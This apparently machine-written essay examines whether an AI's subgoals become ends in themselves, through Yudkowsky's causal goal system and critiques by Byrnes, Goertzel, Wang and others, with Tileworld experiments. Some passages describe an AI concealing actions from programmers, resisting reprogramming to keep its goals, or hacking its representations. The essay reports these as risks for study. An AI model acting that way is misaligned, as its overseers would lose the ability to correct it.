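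Changes may also propagate slowly. Suppose one part of Ruth's mind has registered the cancelled purchase, but the part that writes her shopping list still includes boxes. Buying boxes is now a stale subgoal, even though she knows everything she needs to correct it. Yudkowsky's answer is to have the AI trace the whole path from subgoal to supergoal before acting, and regard any delay in propagation as a malfunction. The AI then has a reason to repair the delay, because acting on old subgoals serves the supergoal badly.

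That reason can disappear when an AI permanently completes its goal, a case *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* considers in a footnote. For example, once an AI that wants only to deliver one letter has delivered it, no action can serve its supergoal any further, so every action has a desirability of zero. Yudkowsky thinks the AI might then do nothing, act at random, or settle on leftover subgoals that it had not yet marked as obsolete.

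The leftover subgoals are possible because the AI clears out old subgoals only to serve the supergoal. Once the letter has arrived, clearing them out has no desirability either. If the clearing-out stops first, some other subgoal, such as keeping the delivery van fuelled, could outlast it. Yudkowsky mentions this only as a curiosity and thinks the AI would behave in an oddly incomplete way. But this is the closest the document comes to functional autonomy, because an AI built as a causal goal system could keep pursuing a means after its end had gone. An open-ended supergoal such as Friendliness avoids the problem because there is always more to do for it.

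Repeated subgoals could turn into habits. An AI that often does X may develop shortcuts for doing X, then use them where X makes no sense. Yudkowsky gives an example of a mistake no human would make. For eight weeks, whenever a programmer asks the AI for the time, it is between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. One day he asks at 7:13, and the AI answers 6:13 because it has formed the habit of starting with "six".

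The AI would see such a habit as undesirable and try to prevent it, since answering wrongly does nothing for the supergoal. Yudkowsky suggests four features that would help:

- The AI records which subgoal each shortcut came from, so that it can cancel the shortcut when the subgoal lapses.
- Programmers help it to recognise harmful actions that a habit might cause.
- It predicts its own behaviour, and avoids forming habits where it will need flexibility or where the risk is high.
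- It quickly checks actions that a person would perform by reflex.

Unlike a caching learner, Yudkowsky's AI would have a record of where each shortcut came from, so it could look up the reason for a shortcut and cancel the shortcut before acting. He makes an exception for decisions that change the goal system itself, where the AI shouldn't use shortcuts at all. A habit there could alter the supergoal, so the AI should always make these decisions deliberately and check their consequences widely.

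The remaining danger is that programmers may give the AI one of their own subgoals as a supergoal. If the AI's supergoal is to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, destroying the solar system to do it is not a mistake by the AI's standards. The programmers wanted the proof so that someone could read it, and they didn't want everyone to die for it, but the AI's supergoal includes neither of these wishes. Re-deriving the subgoals can't correct this error, because the AI already derives them correctly from the wrong supergoal.

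Yudkowsky's remedy is for the programmers to make the AI want each thing for the same reason they do. Suppose they want it to spend most of its time improving itself. He tells them to ask why they want this, instead of making self-improvement a separate supergoal that counts for more than Friendliness. If their reason is that a more capable Friendly AI will help people more in future, they should give the AI that prediction. The AI will then put its effort into self-improvement of its own accord, and will stop if the prediction turns out to be false.

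Programmers could still get the supergoal wrong. Alex_Altair's wiki summary of *Creating Friendly AI* describes a further safeguard, in which the AI treats its supergoals as hypotheses about Friendliness that may be mistaken or incomplete. An AI that took its current supergoal to be correct by definition would resist any change to it.

### Subgoals the AI should not reconsider

Some subgoals in the design, which Yudkowsky calls injunctions, are meant to be followed even when a calculation goes against them. His everyday example is always leaving for the airport thirty minutes early. On most trips the extra time is wasted, and a traveller who looked only at today's traffic might decide to skip it. But the rule works out better over many trips, because the traveller can't foresee everything that might go wrong, and arriving late can mean losing the ticket and the day, while arriving early wastes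 half an hour at most.

A fast AI could usually recheck the reasons behind such a rule before each major decision. A harder case is what he calls an ethical injunction, a rule the AI should never break because a decision to break it is more likely to be mistaken than correct. An example is "Never try to conceal your actions from your programmers." This rule is only a subgoal, with no worth of its own. But if a young AI concludes that hiding something would serve Friendliness, the most likely explanation is that its reasoning or its goals have gone wrong.

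A good argument supports such an injunction as a general policy, but an outside observer could easily mistake it for an end in itself, since the AI keeps to it even when its own calculations favor breaking it. Yudkowsky would let a much more intelligent AI set the injunction aside, provided it left a healthy margin for error in judging its own intelligence. Under this design, the AI therefore re-derives its subgoals continually, except where re-deriving them is less reliable than following the rule. An AI that was still immature would keep to an injunction even if the reason for it disappeared.

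### Could curiosity replace the supergoal?

People kept asking Yudkowsky what would happen if the AI found curiosity more interesting than Friendliness. Something like this seems to happen to people, such as Allport's student, who became absorbed in a subject he first took because it was compulsory.

Yudkowsky thought the question made sense for humans but not for his AI. In people, solving a problem brings bursts of pleasure. The pleasure might strengthen thoughts about curiosity until those thoughts take over, or a person might start pursuing curiosity for the pleasure. His AI chooses whatever it predicts will best fulfil the supergoal. When a way of thinking works well, the AI may give it more computing time or try to improve it, but this doesn't change how much the AI values it. An AI that spent all day on curiosity would still value it only for the discoveries that serve Friendliness.

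The questioner might instead mean that the AI chooses its supergoals using a separate measure of how interesting things are. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know where such a measure would come from.

These answers apply only to an AI built as he specified. Crucially, success changes how such an AI pursues its goals but never changes the goals themselves. Yudkowsky contrasts this with neural networks, in which he thought positive feedback could wipe out whole systems of thought. A programmer could still supply the separate measure of interest by rewarding the AI for exploring, although this would break Yudkowsky's rule against turning a subgoal into a supergoal.

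### Six thousand failures

Other people worried that such an AI would have too little curiosity. Exploration usually finds nothing, so an AI that valued it only for its results might give up after a few attempts, as it gave up on flashing the monitor. Yudkowsky's solution is for the programmers to tell the AI in advance that curiosity rarely succeeds but is very valuable when it does. In his example, they say that one attempt in a thousand leads to a discovery, and the AI is 98 per cent confident that they are right.

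Each failure is then very weak evidence, because an attempt fails 99.9 per cent of the time even if the programmers are right, and always fails if curiosity is useless. The AI's initial odds that curiosity works are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1, and each failure multiplies them by 0.999. Its confidence falls to 10 per cent when the odds reach 1 to 9, which is a fall by a factor of 49 × 9, or 441. That takes ln(441) ÷ −ln(0.999), or 6,086, failures. This matches Yudkowsky's figure, and his other four are also correct.

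Yudkowsky doesn't specify the value of a discovery or of the resources an attempt uses. If each attempt uses resources worth 1 and the AI judges each attempt separately, it will stop when a thousandth of the discovery's value, multiplied by the AI's confidence, falls below 1. The last column below shows how valuable a discovery would have to be for the AI to persist that long.

| Failures in a row | Confidence that curiosity works | Value of a discovery at which the AI would stop here |
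|---|---|---|
| 416 | 97% | 1,031 |
| 947 | 95% | 1,053 |
| 1,694 | 90% | 1,111 |
| 6,086 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 8,483 | 1% | 100,000 |

With discoveries worth 10,000, the AI would therefore make 6,086 failed attempts before giving up, even though the system is working correctly. If the programmers were right, a run of failures that long would have only a 1 in 441 chance, so the AI will usually have made a discovery well before then. But if they were wrong, a clean causal system will pursue a useless subgoal about as stubbornly as any creature of habit. The AI would give up in under two hours at one attempt a second, or in about 117 years at Ruth's rate of one attempt each Saturday.

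Giving the AI new information is a better test of whether it values exploration for itself than watching how long it persists. An observer who saw it make 5,000 failed attempts might well wrongly conclude that it did. In the affirmation example, the AI expected its programmers to deny a real link 1 per cent of the time and a false one 80 per cent of the time, so hearing "curiosity does not lead to discoveries" would cut its confidence from 98 to 38 per cent, as much as about 4,380 failures would. An AI that valued exploration for itself would still value it after hearing the sentence. The two AIs might still behave alike for a while, because with discoveries worth 10,000, the causal AI would make another 1,706 attempts before it stopped.

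The calculation also omits the most important case for stale subgoals, in which a means works for a time and then stops. The AI considers only two possibilities, that curiosity works once in a thousand attempts or that it never works. A single discovery rules out the second and raises the AI's confidence in the first to 100 per cent, and no number of later failures can lower it. If curiosity became useless the next day, the AI would keep exploring for ever, correctly re-deriving the subgoal each time from that fixed belief.

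The AI can avoid this only if it also considers that curiosity may have stopped working. Suppose it believes that each attempt carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that curiosity stops working for good. Its confidence that curiosity still works would then fall to 10 per cent after about 4,200 failures since the last discovery. Yudkowsky expects a learning AI to develop its own theories of when curiosity is useful, and these could include the possibility that it has stopped working. But the causal structure of the goal system doesn't guarantee that they will. Similarly, Ruth's boxes did once help her, and she can drop them only if she can believe that they no longer do.

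Some affirmations would be even harder to disprove. If the programmers can't find an honest explanation that produces the behaviour they want, Yudkowsky would let them simply tell the AI that the behaviour leads "eventually to Friendliness". He treats this as the worst case and thinks the AI could later replace the statement with beliefs based on experience. Until then, the AI could learn very little from its failures, because "eventually" sets no deadline for the benefit.

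### What Yudkowsky and his institute made of it later

Yudkowsky came to disown the 2001 document. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated the part of the theory that describes what a Friendly AI should aim for. A LessWrong reader called Tiiba later quoted him as calling most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" on his homepage, and as telling visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

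The institute had no single view of the document. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong discussion, a reader who had found it through the institute's FAQ wondered why nobody had kept it up to date and whether it was still worth reading. One contributor agreed with Yudkowsky that it was obsolete, but knew a few people at the institute who thought it contained important points found nowhere else. Another said that the 2004 proposal had largely replaced it, and that the institute's thinking didn't follow any one paper. The homepage notice covered everything Yudkowsky had written up to 2001, so it doesn't show whether he had rejected the causal goal system itself or mainly his early account of what the AI should want.

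## Objections to relying on re-derived subgoals

A causal goal system avoids outdated subgoals by repeatedly re-deriving each one from the supergoal using its current beliefs. Critics doubt that a real agent would have the resources to do this, or that its beliefs would be good enough. Some think an intelligent agent ought to let its subgoals become independent of the supergoal.

### The price of checking

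Checking a subgoal uses time and computing power, so an agent short of either must decide how often to check. In a simple model of this trade-off, the agent checks its subgoal every n steps. After each step, the subgoal has a probability p of going stale. Each step taken on a stale subgoal loses L, and each check loses c. If the subgoal is stale when the agent checks it, the agent notices and replaces it at once.

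The first step after a check is always safe. As long as p is small, the chance that the subgoal is stale is about p at the second step, 2p at the third and (n − 1)p at the nth. These chances add up to pn(n − 1)/2 expected stale steps between one check and the next. The average cost per step is therefore:

c/n + pL(n − 1)/2

Waiting longer between checks lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, at −c/n² + pL/2 = 0, which gives:

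n = √(2c / (pL))

With c = 1, p = 0.01 and L = 2, the best interval is √(2 / 0.02) = 10 steps. The table gives the costs for these values, calculated without the approximation for small p.

| Steps between checks | Checking cost per step | Loss per step from stale pursuit | Total cost per step | Share of steps that are stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 2% |
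| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 21% |

An agent on the best schedule therefore spends about 4 per cent of its steps on a stale subgoal. Checking before every step would avoid this entirely, but the overhead would be more than five times as high. If Ruth checked her reasons before every tenth purchase, she might buy up to nine useless loads of boxes. But her buying would still depend on its purpose, because she would stop at the next check.

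The numbers are invented, and different ones can make constant checking worthwhile. Checking before every step is best when c is less than pL, which is 0.02 here, so c would have to be fifty times smaller. Yudkowsky's point about fast computer chips helps his design here. The agent should also check before every step if a stale step lost 200 instead of 2, even with c unchanged, which supports his idea of checking risky acts more thoroughly.

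An agent could also check its subgoals when it gets relevant news instead of on a timetable. Ruth's mind would then need a record that the boxes depend on the house purchase, so that her daughter's message could cancel both. Such records take up memory, and they help only if the news arrives.

Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, argue that the time needed to re-derive subgoals is a more serious problem when an agent chooses which line of reasoning to follow than when it chooses an action. An agent that first predicted the full consequences of each line of reasoning might be far too slow to compete with one that steered its thinking by stored values. They suggest a hybrid agent that uses stored values to choose its thoughts but works out the consequences in full before it acts.

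The demands of checking therefore limit the design but don't make it unworkable. When checks take a lot of time or computation, an agent should run fewer of them, even though it will then sometimes pursue stale subgoals. It will still drop each one at the next successful check.

### Mistakes that re-derivation repeats

Frequent checks don't help if they all start from the same false belief, as Ruth's would until she read her daughter's message. Pursuing a subgoal can also keep the agent away from the evidence that would correct that belief.

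Suppose a courier has two routes to a depot. The main road takes 30 minutes. The bridge took 50 when he last tried it, because of roadworks, so he uses the main road. The roadworks end, and the bridge now takes 20 minutes. Each morning he works out his route afresh and concludes, correctly given what he believes, that the main road is faster, so he keeps taking it and never finds out that the bridge has improved.

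A causal goal system can deal with this by giving information a value. Suppose the courier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the roadworks have ended. Trying the bridge has a 95 per cent chance of wasting 20 minutes, an expected loss of 19 minutes. It also has a 5 per cent chance of saving 10 minutes on this trip and every later one, an expected gain of half a minute per trip. The bridge is therefore worth trying if he expects to make more than 38 trips. But if he is certain that the roadworks are permanent, he will never try it, just as Yudkowsky's AI would never give up curiosity if it were certain that curiosity would always work.

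The courier's mistake shows that re-derivation needs exploration, but it isn't a reason to prefer stored values, because a caching learner also learns nothing about a bridge it doesn't cross.

An agent might also deliberately distort its evidence. Herd and colleagues describe an AI that values bunnies and decides that simulating them is easier than caring for real ones. They call this representation hacking and argue that a fixed goal and careful prediction are not enough to prevent it. The designers would also have to define the goal so that simulated bunnies didn't count.

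Herd and colleagues discuss another remedy, which they credit to Everitt and colleagues (2016). The AI would follow a rule against any action that it expects to shift its beliefs about the world in a particular direction. A fair test can change a belief, but the agent can't know beforehand which way. If it is 60 per cent sure that a subgoal works, a test might leave it 90 per cent sure or 30 per cent sure with equal probability, and the average is still 60. The rule would forbid an action that the agent expects to leave it 90 per cent sure whatever happens, because the agent would be planning to deceive itself. Herd and colleagues think such a rule might work but is complicated enough to add risks of its own.

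A cleanly causal system has less reason than a person to look for evidence in favor of a subgoal, because it loses nothing by giving the subgoal up. Its evidence may still be one-sided, as the courier's is, because its subgoals affect where it looks. Errors limit the design in much the same way as the effort of re-deriving subgoals does, except that no scheduled check is guaranteed to correct a mistake.

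### Values with no record of their reasons

Re-derivation assumes that the agent can tell what goal it is pursuing and ask what that goal is for. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a type of AI for which this would be difficult. In *The technical alignment problem*, part of a series about AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does, the AI has a fixed reward function and a learned value function. The value function starts out random and improves through something like temporal-difference learning. Its current estimate determines which plans appeal to the AI.

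Byrnes also claims more broadly that the human brain's algorithms contain no built-in distinction between instrumental and final preferences. He presents this as his impression and does not report an experiment that tests it. As an example, he describes taking out his smartphone, which he at first did to check Twitter. After a while, he had acquired a preference for taking out the phone and would do it without knowing why.

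The phone habit is what one would expect from a stored value, and Byrnes still calls the preference instrumental. If the phone stopped working, he would presumably reach for it less and less. So even if the brain calculates the appeal of means and ends in the same way, preferences for them could change differently once the reward stops. The more serious problem is that the stored preference doesn't include a reason that the agent could re-examine.

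Such an agent can also attach value to the wrong thing. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches someone in the stomach, and the victim mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. The victim will then feel nervous around Jessa. Byrnes adds that an AI can assign credit only to things it has concepts for. Early in training it has no concepts, so it can't yet have one that matches what its designers are rewarding.

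Stored values may also guide the search for plans, as in the hybrid that Herd and colleagues suggest. Suppose an agent has time to examine ten plans out of a thousand, and its search favours plans like those that used to succeed. It may evaluate all ten correctly and still miss the best plan, because most of the ten pursue something that was once a useful means. If doing nothing is always among the ten, the agent will at least reject any plan that does more harm than good. Ruth, for example, would not buy useless boxes, though she might overlook a better way to spend her Saturday.

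Re-deriving subgoals fails as a safeguard if learned habits also control the evaluation. Someone who always asks whether there are enough boxes for the books, but never whether they are going to move, can check carefully and still get the wrong answer.

One reply is to keep better records. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to note which subgoal each shortcut came from, and Byrnes has speculated about labelling each thing an AI likes with an explanation of how it came to like it. But Byrnes suggests the labels mainly as an aid to researchers, and expects them to play no part in how the AI operates. A researcher could learn from such a label that the AI likes phones because of Twitter, but the label would not make the AI lose interest in phones when Twitter closed unless the AI used it to cancel that value, as Yudkowsky proposed.

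An AI might also resist such corrections. *The technical alignment problem* describes an AI that wants to cure cancer and sees that reprogramming would stop it from doing so, which gives it a reason to keep its present goals. Byrnes thinks that even an AI that couldn't edit its own code could probably influence its learning by choosing what to think about. If a subgoal had become one of the AI's values by then, the AI would have the same reason to protect it as any other value.

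Byrnes expects a dangerous transition during training. At first the AI's goals are wrong, but it isn't capable enough to interfere with the process that corrects them. Once it can interfere, its developers have to hope that it has come to approve of being corrected.

This objection shows that the causal goal system does not describe an AI whose values all come from this kind of learning, because such an AI has no fixed supergoal from which to derive its subgoals. The objection is weaker for an AI that keeps its supergoal separate from its learned skills, as Yudkowsky intended. Bad habits could make that AI search poorly and judge plans badly, but they could not by themselves give it a new supergoal.

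### Predicting stability from a blueprint

In a 2002 mailing-list message, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had warmly endorsed *Creating Friendly AI*, argued that it is very hard to predict from first principles whether a complex system will be stable, and that people's intuitions about it are probably wrong. He compared arguments about goal systems to the informal arguments about weather that were popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. He suspected that the real study of goal stability would begin only when researchers had AIs of roughly chimpanzee intelligence to experiment on.

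Yudkowsky replied on 3 May 2002 that this was the wrong way to look at a Friendly AI, because it would be an intelligent being that makes choices. He argued that seeing its self-improvement as random drift overlooks the forces that make it more than drift. He added that its builders would have failed if a casual observer saw the finished AI as a complex nonlinear system rather than a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve itself.

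Yudkowsky is right that weather is a poor comparison in one respect, because nothing in the weather corrects departures from a target, while an AI trying to keep its supergoal would look for errors and repair them. But a system that makes choices can still behave in ways its builders can't predict. Yudkowsky's reply describes what success would look like, but doesn't give builders a way to find out in advance whether they will achieve it. Goertzel's argument is therefore still a good reason not to rely on the blueprint without tests, though it gives no particular reason to think that a causal goal system would drift.

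*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes encouraging stability through metagoals, which are goals about how an AI's other goals should change. Goertzel doubts that making part of the AI unchangeable would work, because its adaptable parts could find ways around the fixed part, and the AI might persuade or bribe others to alter that part. Yudkowsky's design partly addresses this problem, because its subgoals never compete with the supergoal and so give the AI no motive to get around the supergoal.

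Goertzel's basic metagoal tells the AI to make each change in its goals smaller than the one before:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

- G(t) is the AI's set of goals at time t.
- N is the time between one comparison and the next.
- d is a measure of how different two sets of goals are.
- c is a fixed number below 1.

Suppose each change to an AI's goals must be smaller than c times the previous change. If c is 0.5 and the first change has a size of 8, the next must be smaller than 4, the one after that smaller than 2, and so on, so the goals will always stay within 16 of where they started. If c is 0.9, the limit is 80. The rule makes the changes shrink, but it doesn't return the goals to their starting point. If a subgoal had become an end before the changes died away, the AI would preserve it as carefully as the original supergoal.

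Goertzel doesn't expect the changes to stop completely, because events keep disturbing the AI. He compares the AI to a damped spring that receives random knocks and settles into a small, steady tremor. He also describes versions in which the metagoal or the measure of distance can itself change, and versions that let the AI's top-level goals evolve at a moderate pace.

He then argues that the metagoal would make the whole system a contraction on average, which means that two copies of the AI with different goals would become more alike and eventually settle into the same stable pattern. But the rule doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the two copies start with goals 100 apart, and each changes its goals by 1, then by a half, then by a quarter, and so on. Both obey the rule with c at 0.6, but neither ever moves more than 2 from where it began, so they remain at least 96 apart.

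Goertzel lists seven ways his argument might fail. They include the AI having several stable sets of goals, rare but extreme events, a distance measure that misses important differences, and self-modifications that gradually weaken the metagoal. He calls his proofs sketches and says he is looking for ways to bias an AI towards stability, not for guarantees. His proposal therefore leaves the objection he raised in 2002 largely unanswered. He would probably agree, since he still wants experiments alongside the theory.

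### Preventing one kind of change and inviting another

Goals can change without any subgoal becoming an end in itself. Herd and colleagues distinguish four kinds of change and consider how a fixed goal would affect each.

| Kind of change | Example | Effect of a fixed goal with full prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift: the agent comes to want different things | A person learns to like mushrooms | Prevents it |
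| Representation drift: the agent's concepts change, so its goals apply differently | Someone decides that cows count as pets and deserve the same protection | Makes it more dangerous |
| Motivation hacking: the agent edits its own wants to make them easier to satisfy | A person accepts an implant that produces constant bliss | Reduces the risk, perhaps at a prohibitive cost |
| Representation hacking: the agent changes its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled | A person turns to video games for a sense of achievement | Does not prevent it without a very careful definition of the goal |

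When subgoals become ends, that is a form of motivation drift. Herd and colleagues say that people drift in this way because whatever predicts a reward can become rewarding itself, which is similar to Mill's account of the love of money. They say the obvious remedy is to keep the goal fixed and re-derive subgoals from it in full every time. They treat this as the standard proposal in the AI safety literature and cite Yudkowsky's 2001 document as an example.

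Herd and colleagues' discussion of the bliss implant shows how judging options by present goals would help. Somebody who simply adds up future pleasure will accept the implant, but a person who judges it by their present goals will refuse, because they would stop caring about those goals once it was switched on. Herd and colleagues are not fully convinced that an AI that judges by its present goals would be safe, and want to see the argument applied to specific designs.

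The fixed goal can become ambiguous when the agent's concepts change. Herd and colleagues use an example from a 2016 thesis by Pärnpuu, in which an AI's goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond by an arrangement of carbon atoms. As the AI learns about quarks and deeper levels of physics, it may no longer be clear what that definition refers to. Goals such as human happiness are much harder to define than diamond.

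*The technical alignment problem* gives a similar example of an AI whose goal is to do whatever its programmer wants. At first it models her as a single rational agent. Later it learns that her wishes conflict and vary with the situation, so it is unclear what its goal requires. Byrnes warns that such a crisis could come without notice, after the AI had been reliably helpful for seven years.

Subgoals that have gained value of their own might protect an agent against this. In another of Pärnpuu's examples, a Christian who loses their faith still believes in helping the poor. If they had valued charity only as a way to reach heaven, and had strictly re-derived their subgoals, they would have stopped giving. Herd and colleagues think people keep such values because the subgoal has acquired value of its own, and people then find new reasons for it. They connect this with Richard Loosemore's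 proposal for an AI in which a great many concepts carry some value, so that changing any one of them can't shift its behaviour very far.

This seems to be the best argument for allowing some functional autonomy. But functional autonomy would preserve other former means as well as charity. Someone who learned to shun outsiders for religious reasons might keep shunning them after losing the religion. Whether independent subgoals make an agent safer depends on which ones it has when it loses its central belief, and nobody can be sure of that beforehand.

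Herd and colleagues present the choice as a dilemma and don't resolve it, though they lean towards a brain-like design. A causal goal system avoids motivation drift by making everything it does depend on how it understands one supergoal. Yudkowsky meant his AI to treat its supergoal as a hypothesis that its programmers could correct. Herd and colleagues think such double-checking is wise, but that an instruction such as "Do what I mean" is nearly as hard to define as the goals it is supposed to clarify. The AI could therefore fail to do what its builders wanted even if its subgoals never became ends.

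### Wang's case for independent subgoals

In *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Pei Wang argues that subgoals in an intelligent system have to become independent. Wang designed an AI reasoning system called NARS, which starts with the goals people give it and derives others from them. If it has goal A and a belief that B would help achieve A, it adjusts B's desire-value, a number that sums up how desirable B is given all the goals NARS has considered. If this number is high enough, B becomes a goal, and NARS pursues it separately from A. In a conventional program, by contrast, a subroutine runs only as part of the routine that called it and never outlasts it.

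Wang calls this first stage functional autonomy, after Allport, and thinks it occurs in all intelligent systems. He calls the whole process "goal alienation". By the end, B has become an end in itself, and pursuing it may even prevent the system from achieving A.

He argues that because any real system has limited knowledge and resources, it would be very inefficient, and perhaps impossible, for it to remember where every goal came from and consult that history whenever it acted. Dropping subgoal B as soon as goal A lapses could also be a mistake, since A may only be dormant, or B may be useful for some other goal, now or later. The system doesn't know enough to decide from what has happened to A alone whether B is still worth pursuing.

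These are good reasons not to tie a subgoal permanently to the goal it came from, but a causal goal system doesn't need to do that. To re-derive B, it checks whether B is likely to lead to any of its current goals, which it can do even if it has no record of why it first adopted B. After a holiday, a family keeps its suitcases because it expects to travel again. That expectation is enough reason to keep them, even if the family doesn't value suitcases for themselves.

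Working out such predictions still takes resources, and Wang's argument adds to the earlier one about the resources needed for checking. A system with thousands of subgoals can't keep re-examining them all, so it has to let most of them run unsupervised for a time. NARS limits the damage by constantly discarding low-priority goals, rewarding promising ones, and penalising those that use up resources or lead in a different direction. A subgoal in NARS can therefore outlive its parent goal, but it may not last.

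Wang also considers letting a system adopt only subgoals it can prove are consistent with its original goals. He thinks this would produce a machine that does literally what it is told and has no intelligence, and concludes that banning goal alienation would ban intelligence too. But a system could act on probabilities, as Yudkowsky's AI does, without either demanding proof or letting subgoals become independent of the original goals. Its beliefs can be wrong, so it may pursue a subgoal B that makes its original goal A impossible, as Wang warns. Since the AI wouldn't value B for its own sake, it would only have to correct its mistaken belief about B.

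Wang's human examples are stronger evidence that alienation can be valuable than that it is unavoidable. He mentions people who enjoy music and games for their own sake, and high achievers who take pleasure in the work itself rather than the money or fame it brings. Perhaps a scientist who loves research will do better work than one who keeps re-deriving its usefulness. But an AI wouldn't necessarily need the same love to be persistent, since Yudkowsky's AI could persist with curiosity solely because it predicts that curiosity will be useful.

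So Wang's argument supports the weaker of Allport's two claims, that a subgoal will often keep running for a while without its original motive, but it doesn't show that the design fails. Wang doesn't conclude that AI will get out of control. He thinks the system's experience matters as much as its original goals, because each new goal comes from a parent goal combined with a belief, and beliefs come from experience.

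### Why have a fixed supergoal?

In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist questions the design's starting point, asking why people expect an advanced AI to have an outer "wrapper" that directs all its abilities towards one unchanging goal. Humans became far more capable than other apes without such a structure. Their general skills in planning and reasoning can serve many goals, and people often welcome changes in what they want.

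The standard reply is that an agent with a goal will try to keep it. One respondent points out that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Nostalgebraist accepts that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but says this doesn't explain how the agent came to have a fixed goal.

Another respondent tries to explain why agents with changing goals would tend to become agents with fixed ones, using a story about Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things and keep undoing each other's work. Each would benefit from taking control, and both might prefer to merge into one agent with a stable compromise between their goals. Others in the discussion disagree. One expects learning systems to have a range of values that depend on the situation and keep developing as the systems meet new situations.

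The programmers of a causal goal system give it its fixed supergoal. Nostalgebraist is therefore challenging the assumption that an AI will have this structure even if nobody builds it in, not the design itself. Nostalgebraist cares about the difference because an AI without a fixed goal might be easier to live with, since it could be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are.

Re-derivation would protect such an AI much less. If its top-level goals change with experience, checking a subgoal shows only whether the subgoal serves the AI's current goals. A former subgoal that has already become one of those goals will pass every check. If the Alice story is right, the AI might later make its goals permanent, including the former subgoal.

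## Tests of programmed agents that reconsider their subgoals

Re-derivation is easiest to study in an agent whose programmers have specified both its top-level goal and its subgoals. The top-level goal then stays fixed, and an experimenter can see which subgoal the agent is pursuing and when it drops that subgoal. Researchers have run such experiments since about 1990, mostly in small simulated worlds.

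### When an agent may drop an intention

In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) used formal logic to specify when an agent should give up a goal. They treated an intention as a goal the agent has committed to. The agent keeps the goal until it achieves it, learns that it can't, or finds that the goal is no longer relevant. They wrote this as a specification for programmers to implement and did not test a working program.

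The relevance condition lets an agent drop stale subgoals. An agent can adopt an intention because of its other goals and beliefs. For example, Ruth intends to buy boxes because she believes she is moving. Once she learns that she isn't moving, she can drop the intention. Without this condition she would have to keep buying boxes, because the shop still sells them and she doesn't yet have as many as she planned.

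Cohen and Levesque make the conditions explicit, but those conditions don't specify how often an agent should check them. Ideally, the agent would deliberate exactly when doing so would change its intentions. But it usually can't tell whether it would until it has deliberated, so its builders have to choose a policy and test it.

### Finishing the plan or stopping to think

In *Introducing The Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) presented a simulated world for comparing policies for reconsidering subgoals. An agent moves tiles around a grid to fill holes while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter controls. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best policy to depend largely on the kind of world the agent was in.

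In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. An agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how much information it had, how likely its actions were to work and how fast the world changed.

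Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld. The agent now had to keep itself supplied with fuel, could build stockpiles of tiles, and earned more points for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment, ranging from an agent that seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan to one that stopped to weigh every change it noticed. Each agent faced 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 time steps at each rate.

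The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed agent at every rate of change. The table shows the strength of the evidence for this difference as a t-value, which is the difference in average scores divided by the uncertainty in that difference. A larger t-value means stronger evidence of a difference, but not necessarily a larger difference.

| Rate of change (1 is slowest) | t-value | Statistically significant? |
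|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | No |
| 3 | 3.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 3.15 | Yes |
| 7 | 4.13 | Yes |
| 10 | 5.73 | Yes |
| 15 | 6.69 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 30 | 4.91 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 50 | 2.26 | Yes |
| 60 | 0.71 | No |

Commitment helped most clearly at moderate rates of change. Pollack explains that in a slow world few new options turn up, and the agent usually has time to consider them. As the world speeds up, options disappear while the agent is thinking, so it loses more by pausing. But an agent in a fast world also completes fewer of its tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity hurts it more. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything.

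The advantage was small even at its peak, and beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The result also depends on how long thinking takes compared with acting. This fits the earlier formula for how often to check a subgoal, in which checks should be rarer when they take longer.

Wang argued that limited resources force an intelligent system to let its subgoals become independent. Pollack's committed agents had limited resources and did well by reconsidering less often, but they did not need to value any hole for its own sake. They ignored new options that conflicted with their current plan, unless one looked important enough to trigger an override. The experiment mainly tested whether an agent should ignore distractions, so it is weaker evidence about whether an agent should keep heading for a hole that has disappeared.

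### Replacing a goal that has become impossible

Other agents can replace a goal they can't achieve with a similar one. The developers of MIDCA, a software architecture for agents that monitor their own reasoning, published a test of this ability in 2017. In a simulated world of blocks, the agent earned a point for each block in a tower and another for each joint it cemented with mortar. Its goal was always to build cemented towers, but it sometimes had too little mortar.

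Suppose the agent wants to build a tower of four blocks, which needs three pieces of mortar, and it has only one. It proceeds as follows:

1. Its planner searches for a way to build the cemented tower and fails.
2. A higher-level process, which monitors a record of the agent's reasoning, notices that the planner has produced no plan.
3. This process adopts the goal of giving the planner something achievable, and replaces the cemented tower with an uncemented one.
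4. The planner finds a way to build the uncemented tower.

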